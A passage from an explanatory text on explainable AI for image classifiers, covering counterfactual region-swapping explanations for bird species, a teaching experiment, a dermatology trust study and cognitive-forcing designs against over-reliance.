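Here $f(I)$ is the auklet's grid, written with one row per position, and $f(I')$ is the cormorant's. The matrix $P$ rearranges the cormorant's rows so that any position can replace any other. The list $a$ has a 1 for each position to replace and a 0 for each one to keep, and $\circ$ multiplies each row by its entry. The goal is to change the label with as few replacements as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so the program makes one replacement at a time:

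1. It tries each of the auklet's 49 positions with each of the cormorant's 49, which gives 2,401 possible replacements, and runs the rest of the network on each result.
2. It keeps the replacement that raises the probability of "red-faced cormorant" the most.
3. It repeats the search with the remaining positions until the label changes.

Suppose a toy classifier adds up one number per position and predicts cormorant if the total is above zero. The auklet's beak contributes −3, its crown −1 and its back 0.5, for a total of −3.5. The cormorant's beak contributes 2. Replacing the auklet's crown with the cormorant's beak raises the total to −0.5, which is still below zero. Replacing the auklet's beak instead raises the total to 1.5 and changes the label, so the program marks the beak in both photographs.

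On CUB, changing the label took an average of 5.3 replacements for a similar species and 7.4 for a randomly chosen one. Goyal and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because they come from the classifier, not a second network. The changes affect the classifier's output, but the altered grid may not correspond to any possible bird. In one case, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The marked regions showed the same part in both birds only 20% of the time.

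In the teaching experiment, 26 graduate students in machine learning learned to distinguish pairs of bird species. Each session had nine training photographs and five test photographs. After a wrong answer in training, one group was told only that the answer was wrong, another also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw the two birds with the regions to swap. Nobody got any help during the test. Average accuracy was 71.09% without explanations, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with the swapped regions.

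The order is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The difference from no explanation was significant only at a confidence level of 87%, and the difference from Grad-CAM only at 51%, whereas researchers usually require 95%. Nine people without a machine learning background also scored higher with the swapped regions (72.4%) than without explanations (61.7%), but this group was even smaller.

Teaching avoids some of the problems in the earlier studies, because the students knew which answers were correct and were not deciding whether to trust the classifier. But it requires a classifier that relies on the right features. If a classifier used the lake in a photograph to recognise a grebe, people who learned from a faithful explanation of it would learn to look at the lake. This problem was probably uncommon in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, where the marked regions lay on the bird 97%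 of the time.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a broader comparison, also favours counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change a decision. It tested feature importance, written explanations, similar cases and several other kinds with 286 people, and highlights the shortcomings of confidence scores. On adversarial dog photographs, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that people did best with the confidence score alone. The 2022 study examined how people work with an AI agent in general, not whether they can detect a wrong image label. In the dog test, the other explanations also tended to support the wrong label, so the confidence score may have done best only because it misled people less.

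### Dermatologists and melanoma

Professionals can compare an explanation with their own knowledge. Chanda and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Along with its diagnosis, the system names features that dermatologists use and marks them in the image. Dermatologists in the study first diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well.

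The system's diagnoses made the dermatologists more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. The explanations increased their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. The conditions came in a fixed order, so growing familiarity with the system may account for part of these increases.

Higher trust is useful if it leads dermatologists to follow correct advice they would otherwise have ignored, but dangerous if it also leads them to follow wrong advice more often. An average trust rating does not separate these effects. A better measure would compare how often dermatologists follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong, with and without explanations. If the explanations raise both rates equally, they have made the system more persuasive without helping dermatologists recognise its errors.

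### Deciding before seeing the answer

People over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong advice because it comes from the system. Changing when they see the advice may reduce over-reliance more than a better explanation would. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) discusses a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about the problem themselves. One of their three designs was a two-step procedure in which people made their own decision before seeing the system's. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did. Green and Chen had found in 2019 that a two-step procedure also improved the joint performance of people and the system.

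A bird identification program could use a forcing design by asking for the user's guess before it displays "western grebe" and the heatmap. Users might dislike this, since Buçinca and colleagues' participants liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations. A company that chose between the two based on customer preference would probably pick plain explanations and leave its users more likely to accept wrong answers.
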